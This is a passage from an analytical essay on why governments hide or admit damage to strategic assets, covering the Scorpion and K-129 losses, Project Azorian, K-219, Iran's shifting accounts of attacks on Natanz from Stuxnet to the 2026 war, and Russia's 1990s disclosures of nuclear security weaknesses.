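USS Scorpion disappeared in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. According to the U.S. Navy's *Scorpion (SSN-589)*, the Navy began a search when the boat was overdue and declared the crew presumed lost on 5 June. It found the wreck in late October, more than 10,000 feet down and about 400 miles southwest of the Azores, and announced the discovery on 30 October. According to HistoryNet, the Navy published a summary of the inquiry's findings in January 1969, which said that the available evidence could not establish the cause with certainty.

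That summary was accurate but left out the court's best guess. Findings declassified in 1993 show that the court thought the most likely cause was the explosion of a large charge outside the hull, according to the defence news site 19FortyFive. A U.S. Naval Institute article says the declassified report also revealed that the Navy had diverted Scorpion to shadow a group of Soviet ships. If the Navy had published both details in 1969, many Americans would have asked whether the Soviets had sunk the boat. The Navy may have left them out for fear of that question, although routine classification would explain the omission equally well.

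The cause is still disputed. *Why the USS SCORPION (SSN 589) Was Lost 50 years Ago* (IUSSCAA, 2018), by a former naval intelligence analyst, offers one explanation based on hydrophone recordings, recovered wreckage and observations of the wreck. Another HistoryNet article makes the more serious claim that the Navy concealed what it knew about the loss from the start, based partly on what a navy radioman remembered overhearing from senior officers. If he was right about the timing, the Navy delayed its announcement by days, too short a delay to have helped it much in any negotiation.

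### K-129

The United States knew more than the Soviet Union about the loss of the Soviet submarine K-129. The submarine sank northwest of Hawaii in March 1968 with its entire crew and three nuclear-armed missiles. The Soviet navy searched for it without success, and the government announced nothing. American hydrophones had recorded the loss, and the United States found the wreck within months at a depth of 16,500 feet.

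Soviet silence therefore could not mislead Washington about the balance of forces, although Moscow may not have realized this. It did keep the news from Soviet citizens, and it let the United States examine the wreck without having to answer questions about it.

The CIA decided to lift the submarine off the seabed in an operation called Project Azorian. In *Intelligence Value of Project AZORIAN*, written in May 1974, CIA director William Colby told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, what the United States hoped to gain. Colby was writing on behalf of the board that represented the American intelligence agencies. The board most wanted the cipher machines and related papers, a nuclear warhead, and parts of a missile. It expected much less from the sonar, which was obsolete. Six years after the sinking, the loss no longer affected the military balance, but the board still called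 the wreck's intelligence value unique.

In *Project Azorian*, Aid, Burr and Blanton (2010) reconstruct the operation from an internal CIA history. Officials at first gave it a 10 percent chance of success. The CIA built a special ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, and passed it off as a deep-sea mining vessel belonging to the businessman Howard Hughes. In 1972 several senior defence officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling the project because of its cost and political risk, but President Nixon kept it going. He approved the mission in June 1974 on condition that work at the site not start until he had returned from a summit in Moscow. The ship arrived on 4 July, the day after he left Moscow.

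Two Soviet naval vessels watched the Glomar Explorer for almost 14 days. The Americans stacked crates on its helicopter deck so that nobody could land, and prepared to destroy sensitive material if the Soviets tried to board. According to Invention & Technology's *Top Secret*, the Soviet crews did not know a salvage operation was under way. The ship secured part of the submarine on 8 August, but most of the boat had broken away during the lift. A panel of Russian experts concluded in 1993 that the Americans had recovered at least two nuclear torpedoes. The CIA has not disclosed what it learned from them.

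### The story gets out

In June 1974 burglars stole documents from one of Hughes's offices in Los Angeles, including one that linked him to the CIA and the ship. The police search for the papers started rumours among journalists. In early February 1975 the Los Angeles Times published a garbled account that placed the submarine in the Atlantic. Colby personally asked editors not to print more. According to Time's *The Great Submarine Snatch*, he argued that Moscow had not yet noticed. The CIA still hoped to send the ship back for the rest of the submarine.

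The columnist Jack Anderson broke the story on the radio on 18 March, and Seymour Hersh published a long article in the New York Times the next day. President Ford met his advisers that morning to decide what to say. The White House memorandum *Matador Meeting* (1975) records their disagreement ("Matador" was the codename for the planned second mission). James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, wanted to acknowledge the basic facts. He called the operation a marvel and warned that people would take "no comment" as confirmation.

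Colby disagreed. "I think we should not put the Soviet Union under such pressure to respond," he said, and recalled the U-2 affair of May 1960. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, President Eisenhower had accepted responsibility for the flight, and a summit in Paris had collapsed. Colby won the argument and the administration refused to comment, according to the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted (2012).

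Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, handed Kissinger a private note from his government. The note cited only press reports, so it did not reveal whether Soviet intelligence had known anything before they appeared. In it, the Soviet government objected to reports that the Americans had recovered the bodies of Soviet sailors and put them back into the sea. It asked for an explanation, full information about the bodies and confirmation that any operations had stopped. It also called the submarine Soviet property, which it had never done in public.

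In *Soviet Query on Submarine Salvage*, Kissinger (1975) advised Ford on how to answer the Soviets. The United States could partly confirm the story by naming the three sailors it had identified, but Kissinger thought this "extremely risky" because the Soviets could keep a written admission and use it whenever they wanted. He proposed telling Dobrynin in person that the United States would not confirm, deny or otherwise comment.

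Dobrynin gives a different account of their next meeting, on 3 April. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1975), he wrote that Kissinger assured him the United States would not conduct operations involving Soviet submarines "now or in the future". At the time, the CIA was still preparing to return to the wreck. Either Kissinger gave a false assurance or Dobrynin recorded it as firmer than it was. Both governments had an interest in keeping the dispute small, and in the same conversation Kissinger asked for a quick answer about the timing of a visit to the United States by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

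A Soviet tug had been stationed over the wreck since 28 March. In *Project MATADOR*, Kissinger told Ford in June that preparations had continued partly because an abrupt halt would have confirmed the press stories. He warned that even an "inadvertent" bump from another vessel could disable the recovery equipment, and he recommended ending the project. Ford agreed on 16 June.

The CIA gave the public the same answer that Kissinger had proposed to give Dobrynin. When the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi requested documents about the CIA's attempts to suppress the story, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" any connection with the ship. An appeals court upheld this position in 1976, and lawyers still call such a reply a "Glomar response". In 1992 the United States gave Russian President Boris Yeltsin a film of the burial at sea of the sailors whose bodies it had recovered. The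 CIA did not release its internal history of the operation until 2010.

### Why both governments stayed quiet

By April 1975 neither government could hope to fool the other. The political scientist Austin Carson explains this kind of silence in *Secret Wars* (2018), arguing that rivals sometimes tacitly cooperate to keep secret an operation that both know about. During the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American leaders knew but did not announce it, because the public might have demanded a wider war.

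Carson wrote about covert military intervention, but his theory fits the K-129 dispute well. Colby wanted to spare Soviet leaders the pressure to respond. They did respond, but largely out of public view, with a private note and a tug. The two governments could disagree sharply about the wreck without having to treat it as a public crisis.

American officials had not been sure that the Soviet Union would cooperate in this way. The 40 Committee's *Memorandum for the Record* (1975) describes a January meeting of the committee, which approved covert operations. Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, predicted that the Soviets "would really explode" over a second salvage attempt. Kissinger asked whether they would want an incident at all. The Soviets did not want a public one, but they were prepared to obstruct another salvage. According to the committee's record of its 5 June meeting,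 Kissinger called a second mission "clearly illegal" and saw no way to go back with a Soviet ship at the site.

Each side also had reasons for secrecy outside Carson's theory. If Soviet leaders had spoken publicly, they would have had to tell their own citizens that they had lost a crew, failed to find the boat and let the Americans raise part of it. The CIA wanted to protect its second mission until June 1975. It kept refusing to comment for years after that mission was cancelled, which fits Carson's explanation better. But its silence continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, when there was no longer a superpower rival to restrain, so bureaucratic habit must account for at least some of it.

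Until the leak in February 1975, the United States was trying to keep the Soviet Union from learning of the salvage, since Soviet ships could have stopped it. This was ordinary concealment of a clandestine capability. The secrecy became mutual only after each government had learned from the newspapers what the other knew.

### K-219

On 3 October 1986 an explosion tore open a missile tube on K-219, a Soviet submarine on patrol in the Atlantic near Bermuda. The submarine carried 16 ballistic missiles with about 30 nuclear warheads. Three men died in the blast and fire. A fourth, Sergey Preminin, died after shutting down a reactor by hand. The crew and rescue ships tried for three days to save the submarine, but the tow line broke and K-219 sank on 6 October.

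This time Moscow told Washington about the accident almost at once. In his *Diary Entry* of 4 October, Reagan (1986) wrote that Gorbachev had sent a message about the fire, and added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) reported that the message arrived two hours before TASS, the Soviet news agency, told the public. In it, Moscow promised that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. According to the newspaper, the fire was the first such accident that Moscow had officially confirmed.

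Gorbachev and Reagan were due to meet in Reykjavik on 11 October to negotiate about nuclear weapons. Moscow had little to hide about the loss of K-219, although under the bargaining theory we might expect more secrecy than usual just before such a meeting. The Soviet Union had more than 900 missiles on submarines, and the accident removed less than 2 percent of them. The boat had also spent three days damaged on the surface near the American coast, where American forces could watch it. A denial would probably have failed within days, and Gorbachev would have arrived in Reykjavik having just lied about nuclear safety.

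Gorbachev had reason to avoid that, because in April the Soviet government had been slow to admit the explosion at Chernobyl, and its secrecy had damaged its reputation abroad. He also valued the Reykjavik summit. *Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1986) records him saying on 22 September that it would be "very useful" if they could pull it off. Western diplomats quoted by The Christian Science Monitor thought Moscow had spoken up to keep relations steady before the meeting.

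The National Security Archive (2016) gives both explanations, drawing on a transcript of the Politburo's meeting on the day the boat sank. The transcript (Politburo, 1986) supports them only indirectly. It does not mention Chernobyl, and it does not record the decision to tell Reagan about the fire, because the leadership had already told him by then. It does show that Gorbachev was pleased with the results, since Reagan had thanked him and offered help, and that he wanted to handle news of the sinking the same way. At the end of the meeting, he turned to the draft agreements he was preparing for the talks with Reagan.

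The Politburo also discussed what to leave out of the announcement. Gorbachev first suggested saying that experts saw a possibility of radioactive contamination at great depth. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted to add that it would not be dangerous. Gorbachev then proposed the vaguer statement that experts were studying the consequences, and later said the announcement should rule out contamination altogether. The navy's commander, Vladimir Chernavin, had told them that corrosion would eventually spread some radioactivity, although it would not reach the surface. The Politburo therefore disclosed the accident but minimized one of its effects.

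Gorbachev asked repeatedly what the Americans could learn from the wreck. Chernavin said the crew had removed the documents and codes, and the design was too old to contain new secrets. But some punch cards had gone down in a special safe, and he did not know what had happened to them. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev thought the cards would be useful only to someone who knew the exact planned launch position. Dobrynin, who had delivered the protest over K-129, reminded the meeting that the Americans had raised part of a submarine before. He suggested leaving ships at the site to stop them from doing it again.

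So the Politburo worried much more about the wreck of K-219 than about having one fewer submarine. Its openness about the accident does not show that it would have admitted a larger weakness, or one the Americans could not see.

This openness did not become a habit. Kudrik (2003), writing for the environmental group Bellona, compares K-219 with the Russian submarine Kursk, which sank in August 2000. President Vladimir Putin stayed on holiday and took four days to accept foreign help. Kudrik argues that in both cases the leadership said the cause was unknown, tried to calm the public and took steps to keep the Americans away from the wreck.

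## Iran's accounts of damage at Natanz

With sabotage, unlike the loss of a submarine, the attacker knows first and may be able to check the damage. Iran has repeatedly faced this problem at Natanz, its main uranium enrichment site. After each major attack there, it sooner or later admitted that something had happened but usually understated the damage. Its accounts can be compared with outsiders' counts of its centrifuges and satellite photographs of its buildings.

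Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of the isotope needed for a chain reaction. That share usually needs to be 3 to 5 percent in fuel for power reactors and about 90 percent in nuclear weapons. Iran says its programme is peaceful. Other governments have offered to lift sanctions if it limits enrichment, so its centrifuges give it leverage. If Iran loses some of them, it has less to give up in a deal and would need longer to make material for a bomb if the talks failed.

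### Stuxnet, 2009 to 2010

Stuxnet, malware reportedly created by the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuge motors and hid the changes from the operators. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed by November 2009.

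The estimate is based on quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. The centrifuges at Natanz were in groups of 164, called cascades, and inspectors recorded which cascades were enriching uranium. In one section of 18 cascades, the number enriching fell from 12 in June 2009 to six in November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18.

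Inspectors could learn much less about the cause of the damage. Iran had never let them examine the plant's control equipment in detail, and it had not declared which power units set the speed of the motors. Albright and colleagues therefore could not confirm that Natanz used the power units that Stuxnet was written to attack. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, also broke at a rate of up to 10 percent a year without sabotage, and a badly made batch might have explained the losses. Output of enriched uranium rose during the three months in which most of the damage appeared.

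The IAEA reported the disconnected cascades in February 2010, four months before anyone publicly identified Stuxnet. Iran may have been silent about the malware in those months because it didn't know about it, rather than to conceal it. Stuxnet switched off the alarms that would have alerted operators to the changes in centrifuge speed, and Albright and colleagues thought it unclear when Iran had learned of the attack.

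Iran's account changed in stages after the malware became public. In September 2010 Iran said that Stuxnet had infected the computers of staff at its nuclear power plant but had not affected the plant. In November Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, told state media that the virus had "faced a dead end", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet*. On 23 November he said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that Iranian vigilance had kept it from harming equipment.

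Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad contradicted him. He told reporters that Iran's enemies had "succeeded in creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges", but that Iranian experts had solved the problem. This was the first time Iran had said malware affected its centrifuges, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus*. The Jerusalem Post's *Ahmadinejad admits centrifuges damaged by virus* reported that other officials still denied any harm to the programme and also denied that enrichment had stopped that month, although the IAEA had just reported a one-day halt.

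Ahmadinejad also announced a date for new nuclear talks when he admitted to the malware. This was an odd time to reveal a weakness if he had been hiding it to get better terms. The IAEA's report had made a flat denial harder to sustain. On the same day, attackers in Tehran had killed one nuclear engineer and injured another scientist, and Ahmadinejad blamed the United States and Israel. Admitting to the malware helped him present Iran as the victim of a campaign.

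When Ahmadinejad called the number of affected centrifuges "limited", he was using spin in Mearsheimer's sense. The word was accurate, since a tenth of the centrifuges is a limited number, but it played down the damage. If the estimate of 1,000 damaged centrifuges is right, Salehi's claim that the malware had harmed no equipment was false, though he may not have known that.

Iran also recovered quickly. It replaced the lost machines with hundreds of new ones, according to a February 2011 Washington Post report summarised by Daily Alert. That month, Albright's Institute for Science and International Security found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. Iranian state television soon quoted this finding as evidence that Iran had neutralized the malware, according to Trend's *Iran neutralizes nuclear malware* (2011).

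Iran Times also quoted the institute's estimate that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in total. Iran had 9,000 in place and had lost an estimated 1,000 to ordinary breakage, so losing another 1,000 would have left it with enough material for 1,000 to 4,000 more. Inspectors could count installed centrifuges more easily than spare materials, so the size of this reserve was probably a more useful secret than the number of broken machines.

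At least some Americans thought Iran's troubles had diplomatic value. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, a paper from the United States Institute of Peace, called them "a key for U.S. diplomacy" and noted that only about 60 percent of the installed centrifuges were enriching uranium. Iran therefore had some reason to fear that its rivals would use signs of weakness against it.

### The fire of July 2020

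On 2 July 2020, an explosion and fire destroyed about three quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power*. Iran had begun building the plant in 2012 to assemble advanced centrifuges. It kept the plant closed under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and opened it after President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018.

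Three days after the fire, Iran's Atomic Energy Organization said it knew the cause but would not reveal it because of "security considerations". *Explosion at Natanz* (Rouhi, 2020) cites mounting circumstantial evidence of American and Israeli sabotage. Iran could not hide the state of the building, which satellites photographed on 4 and 5 July. The Institute for Science and International Security judged the damage to the main assembly hall probably irreparable.

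Iranian officials expected the fire to delay production of advanced centrifuges by several months, while some outside experts expected a delay of one or two years. By the following April, Iran had installed 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m centrifuges within five months and had started a small batch of the newer IR-6. The fire had not halted Iran's advanced centrifuge programme, although Iran may have assembled those machines before the fire or somewhere else.

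Attackers and their allies have reason to overstate what sabotage achieved, because a large estimate makes the operation look worthwhile and the target look weak. Rouhi recalled early estimates that Stuxnet had set Iran back three to five years, while some analysts later concluded that it might have had no significant effect. A researcher who assumes the truth lies halfway between the two sides' claims could therefore still be very wrong.

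### The blackout of April 2021

Iran and the United States began indirect talks in Vienna on 6 April 2021 to bring both countries back into the 2015 deal. Five days later, explosives apparently cut the main power supply at Natanz, and the emergency supply failed too. A centrifuge that loses power suddenly can shake itself apart, so the attackers may have destroyed many machines just by cutting the power. American and Israeli sources told reporters that Israel was responsible. The White House said the United States had played no part.

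Iranian officials first reported no damage. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for the Atomic Energy Organization, then conceded that a "small explosion" had damaged parts of the site, and promised quick repairs. He spoke from a hospital bed after falling into a 20-foot hole while inspecting the site. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, saw the fall as a sign that the damage was serious in places, since nuclear plants do not normally have open holes that deep.

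The first official account may have been honest, even though it later changed. Rotors are inside metal casings, and The Intercept suggested that technicians might have found the broken ones only when they opened the machines. Salehi, who was again in charge of the nuclear programme, said that enrichment was continuing "vigorously" and that only IR-1 centrifuges had been damaged.

Another Iranian politician, Alireza Zakani, described far worse damage. Zakani, who headed parliament's research centre, said that the attack had destroyed "thousands of centrifuges", according to a timeline by USIP. He also claimed that the attackers had smuggled 300 pounds of explosives into Natanz inside equipment that Iran had sent abroad for repair. Some members of parliament wanted to end the Vienna talks, so evidence that the government had failed to protect the site was useful to them.

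News reports put the setback at up to nine months. Heinonen thought Iran could recover in about six months by abandoning the damaged cascades and installing IR-2ms elsewhere in the hall. He estimated that one IR-2m did the work of four IR-1s, so 1,500 of them would match the output of the roughly 6,000 IR-1s at Natanz.

Iran also announced on 13 April that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, up from 20 percent. Foreign minister Mohammad Javad Zarif denied that the attack had weakened Iran's bargaining power and said it "will strengthen our position in the negotiations". Jensen and colleagues predicted that states that have performed badly would make this kind of display. Enriching to 60 percent was much harder to dismiss than a claim that repairs were going well, because it brought Iran closer to weapons-grade material even if it had fewer centrifuges.

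### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel bombed Natanz openly on 13 June 2025, at the start of a 12-day war. According to the IAEA's *Statement on the Situation in Iran*, Iran told the agency that morning that the attack had affected Natanz but had not yet touched Fordow or Isfahan, two other important nuclear sites. Kamalvandi then told Iranian media that the attacks had caused "limited surface damage" and that Iran had already moved much of its critical equipment to safety, according to IRNA's *No casualties in Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025).

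Kamalvandi was right that the visible damage was above ground, but it was not limited. The attack destroyed the surface part of a pilot plant where Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent, along with the main and emergency power supplies. The large underground halls were harder to assess. On 16 June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported no indication of a physical attack on them but warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges inside, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites*. Later that week the IAEA found signs of direct impacts on the halls in satellite images. The Institute for Science and International Security also raised its estimate of the damage after seeing two or three small craters above the halls, as described in its *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*.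 For a few days, Kamalvandi's account of the underground halls was not far from what independent experts could see.

The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA identified two impact holes above the underground halls at Natanz. Trump said that American bombs had "obliterated" key facilities.

Iranian officials then contradicted one another within a day. On 25 June foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said that Iran's nuclear installations were "badly damaged, that's for sure". The Daily Herald called this the first Iranian comment on how much damage the American strikes had done. On 26 June the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the strikes had done "nothing significant" and accused Trump of exaggerating. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi called the damage "serious", according to L'Orient Today's *Iran says no plan for new US nuclear talks*.

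Iran and the United States had been negotiating since April. The United States had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iran had refused. After the strikes, Trump said he would ask only for what he had asked for before, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 26, 2025* (2025). In Fearon's model, a weakened state should face a larger demand, but the United States had already demanded an end to all enrichment and could not ask for a larger cut.

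Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the war. In September 2025 the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo to restart inspections, but Iranian officials declared it void after the United Nations restored sanctions. Massoud (2025) reported in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* that inspectors had returned to some sites but not to the three that the United States had bombed. Iran cited "security reasons" for keeping them out. In an October interview reported by the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda (2025), Grossi said that the damage was severe but that Iran still had its technical knowledge. The IAEA had inspected the sites just before the war and had monitored them by satellite since.

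A few days after a new war began on 28 February 2026, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that the attackers had hit Natanz again, while Grossi still saw no indication that they had hit any nuclear facility. The next day the IAEA confirmed from satellite images that the entrance buildings of the underground plant were damaged, as The Hans India's *Partial damage to entrance buildings of Iran's Natanz nuclear site* reported. Iran had announced this damage before the inspectors could see it, whereas in 2021 it had at first denied real damage.

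Iran did not let inspectors examine the damage. In August its atomic chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. On 27 October Grossi told the council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*. He relied on observation from outside the sites, which cannot rule out work underground.

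In November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, set broader terms, under which inspectors would have no access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's demands, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). By then the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for almost 18 months. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) pointed out that the agency's figure of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent describes the stockpile on 13 June 2025, not its current size or location.

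### Statements and measurements side by side

| Date | What Iran said | What others measured or estimated | State of negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stuxnet** | | | |
| September to 23 November 2010 | Malware reached nuclear sites but harmed no equipment | 11 of 18 cascades in one section disconnected by January 2010 | New talks in prospect |
| 29 November 2010 | Problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges | About 1,000 lost, more than a tenth of the total | Date for talks announced the same day |
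| **Fire and blackout** | | | |
| July 2020 | Cause known but secret; delay of several months | Main hall probably beyond repair; delay of one to two years | United States outside the 2015 deal |
| April 2021 | No damage, then damage that was quick to repair | Six to nine months to recover | First week of the Vienna talks |
| **Air strikes** | | | |
| 13 June 2025 | "Limited surface damage" | Pilot plant and power supplies destroyed; signs of underground hits found later | US-Iranian talks since April |
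| 25 and 26 June 2025 | "Badly damaged", "serious" and "nothing significant" | Two impact holes above the underground halls | US demand for zero enrichment unchanged |
| March 2026 | Attackers hit Natanz again | Damage to entrance buildings, confirmed a day later | Open war |
| August to November 2026 | No inspection until Iran's conditions are met | No visible repairs; uranium stockpile unverified | Referral to the Security Council |

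### Why Iran played the damage down

The bargaining explanation fits the 2021 blackout best. Iran and the United States were discussing limits on the same centrifuges that the attack had damaged, and Zarif publicly linked the attack to Iran's position in the talks. When Biden took office that January, outside experts thought Iran needed two or three months to make enough material for a bomb. If a lack of working centrifuges had lengthened that time, the United States could have waited for better terms with less risk. But Iran also played down the 2020 fire, when no such talks were under way.

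Iran was more secretive about causes than about damage because it was embarrassed by infiltration. A mole carried an early version of Stuxnet into Natanz on a USB stick, according to The Intercept, and outside engineers later brought in other versions on their laptops without knowing it. If Zakani was right about the explosives in 2021, Iranian security failed then too. When Salehi claimed in 2010 that vigilance had defeated the malware, he seemed to be defending his organization. Officials may have refused to explain the 2020 fire for the same reason, although investigators sometimes need secrecy to catch an insider.

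Domestic politics influenced how Iranian officials described the damage. After the fire, one member of parliament blamed "infiltration" and "espionage" by IAEA inspectors. President Hassan Rouhani wanted to preserve the nuclear deal, and every report of serious damage helped opponents who wanted to expel the inspectors. His government therefore had reason to minimize the attacks regardless of how foreign governments would react, while his critics had reason to exaggerate them. In 2025 Khamenei was telling Iranians that their country had humiliated the United States, so he could hardly admit that American bombs had wrecked Iran's nuclear plants.

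A government that wants to avoid pressure to retaliate should avoid naming an attacker. Iran avoided naming one in July 2020, but in 2021 Zarif blamed Israel within a day or so and promised revenge. He also said Iran would not let the sabotage affect the talks. Describing the damage as small may have made it easier to keep negotiating despite that promise, but there is no direct evidence that Iranian officials reasoned this way.

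By 2025 Iran's interests had changed, because Trump repeatedly threatened to bomb it again if it resumed its nuclear programme. In the accident example, a disabled state gets worse terms if its rival knows the truth. But a rival that wants to stop a state from becoming stronger has less reason to attack if it believes the source of that strength is already gone, as with Iraq's weapons. Calling the damage "serious", as Araghchi did, was therefore safer for Iran than Khamenei's "nothing significant", which implied that there was still something to bomb.

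But admitting the damage did not keep Iran safe. Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, wrote in testimony to Congress in 2026 that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. The United States still went to war that year. According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio also pointed to Iran's missiles and to an expected Israeli attack. Washington had reason to claim both that it had destroyed the programme in 2025 and that the programme was dangerous enough to justify a war in 2026.

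### Whether minimizing worked

Iran's statements probably did little to mislead the attackers. Albright and colleagues pointed out that if Stuxnet was aimed at Natanz, its creators knew details of the control equipment that even the IAEA did not. A government with sources that good could probably find out what its malware had done, and it could also read the inspectors' cascade counts. Satellites supplied much of the evidence of damage after the 2020 fire and the 2025 strikes.

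Iran had its best chance of misleading others in April 2021. An attacker who cuts the power to an underground hall knows that the centrifuges have stopped but not how many have broken, much as someone who sabotaged an AI project might not know which systems still worked. Iran was also negotiating with countries other than the attacker. American negotiators may have known less than Israel about the operation, and European, Russian and Chinese diplomats were also in the talks. But Heinonen publicly doubted the official account within two days, and there is no evidence that the account won Iran better terms.

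Closing the sites has been more effective than playing down the damage. Since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has been able to check the underground equipment or measure the uranium, which remains one of Iran's strengths. Closing the sites also lets Iran bargain over inspections, which Gharibabadi offered only in return for an end to the war and American concessions. Secrecy has a military purpose too, since a detailed list of what survived would help anyone planning another strike. Iran accuses the IAEA of having helped its attackers, which Grossi rejects.

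Iran has been far more willing to publicize attacks than to let outsiders measure their effects. In 2021 it called the blackout "nuclear terrorism". In July 2026 it announced that American strikes had targeted an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, and pressed the IAEA to condemn them, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026). Such publicity can win sympathy, and it supports Iran's argument that normal inspections are impossible in wartime. It also reveals very little. When Iran reported the new strike on Natanz in March 2026, the attackers already knew where their bombs had landed, and the underground plant had been out of action since the previous June.

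## Russia's disclosure of nuclear security weaknesses to the United States

Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Russia, by contrast, let American specialists into many of its nuclear sites in the 1990s, showed them where the fences, alarms and records were inadequate, and accepted American money for repairs. This was a big change for a country whose Soviet rulers had hidden even the deaths of their rocket engineers. But Russia kept some sites closed, and its choice of which ones helps explain its motives.

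### What the Americans paid for

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left Russia with about 600 tonnes of uranium and plutonium suitable for weapons. A bomb needs as little as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Soviet authorities had protected this material by closing whole cities to outsiders, watching the workers and punishing offenders severely. Once these controls weakened, insiders who wanted to steal the material faced few technical obstacles.

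In 1991 Congress authorized the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Defense Department used it to help Russia destroy missiles, silos and submarines and to protect stored warheads. The Energy Department began working with Russia on nuclear material in 1993. The department paid for fences, metal doors, seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and instruments and databases to track how much material each building held.

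*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, put the money authorized for all such programmes since 1992 at $6.4 billion. About $2.65 billion was for destroying weapons, a similar sum was for guarding them, and $1.1 billion was for converting military plants and research to civilian use. By January 2003 the Energy Department had helped protect 228 tonnes of nuclear material, or 38 percent of the total. In 2007 GAO reported that the two departments had improved security at 62 warhead sites and planned to help at 35 more by the end of 2008.

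### Thefts that Russia acknowledged

Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow, was the first known thief of bomb-grade material in Russia. Between May and September 1992 he pocketed 50 to 70 grams of uranium at a time while his colleagues were out smoking, according to Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov* (the title gives him a different first name). He collected 1.5 kilograms, which he kept in a jar on his balcony. The plant had no detectors at its doors, and it wrote off a percentage of its uranium as unavoidable loss. Police caught him at Podolsk railway station that October, and a court gave him three years' probation. The uranium was 90 percent enriched, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001*.

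Two thefts of naval fuel followed in 1993. In July thieves took fuel rods containing 1.8 kilograms of uranium from the base at Andreeva Guba in the far north. Frontline's *Andreeva Guba* recounts that a guard monitored the base's alarm around the clock, but he was in on the theft. In November a naval officer took about 4.5 kilograms of uranium from a Murmansk shipyard and hid it in a garage. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'* reported that his brother, who worked at the shipyard, had told him it was poorly guarded. Police arrested three people, including two naval officers, according to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*.

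Accounts of these thefts don't always agree. Bellona (2002) describes a 1992 theft of 15 kilograms of submarine fuel near Murmansk, but this may be a garbled account of the shipyard case. None of the amounts was enough for a bomb, and the naval fuel was only 20 to 36 percent enriched.

In *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security*, Mytsykov (1995), an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, gave a frank account of the underlying problems, based on the prosecutor's files. He counted about ten criminal cases in four years. At the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, a storekeeper had stolen 5.5 kilograms of unenriched uranium, along with platinum, titanium and almost 50 kilograms of tantalum. Investigators could not establish a shortage because nobody had taken an inventory.

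The Mayak plant in the Urals treated losses of 0.08 to 0.85 percent as normal, or 0.8 to 8.5 kilograms for every tonne it processed. If the true loss was at the bottom of that range, a thief could take more than 7 kilograms per tonne before the records looked unusual. In a test at another weapons plant, guards let through one in every two or three people carrying material out. Mytsykov described a shipyard where the railway ramp used for transferring warheads was outside the guarded zone.

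He published this in a Russian journal, where thieves could read it as easily as American officials could. His office did not run the plants, so it had less reason to fear blame than the atomic ministry did. He also insisted that Russian security was good enough in general, and dismissed claims that nuclear material was flowing out everywhere.

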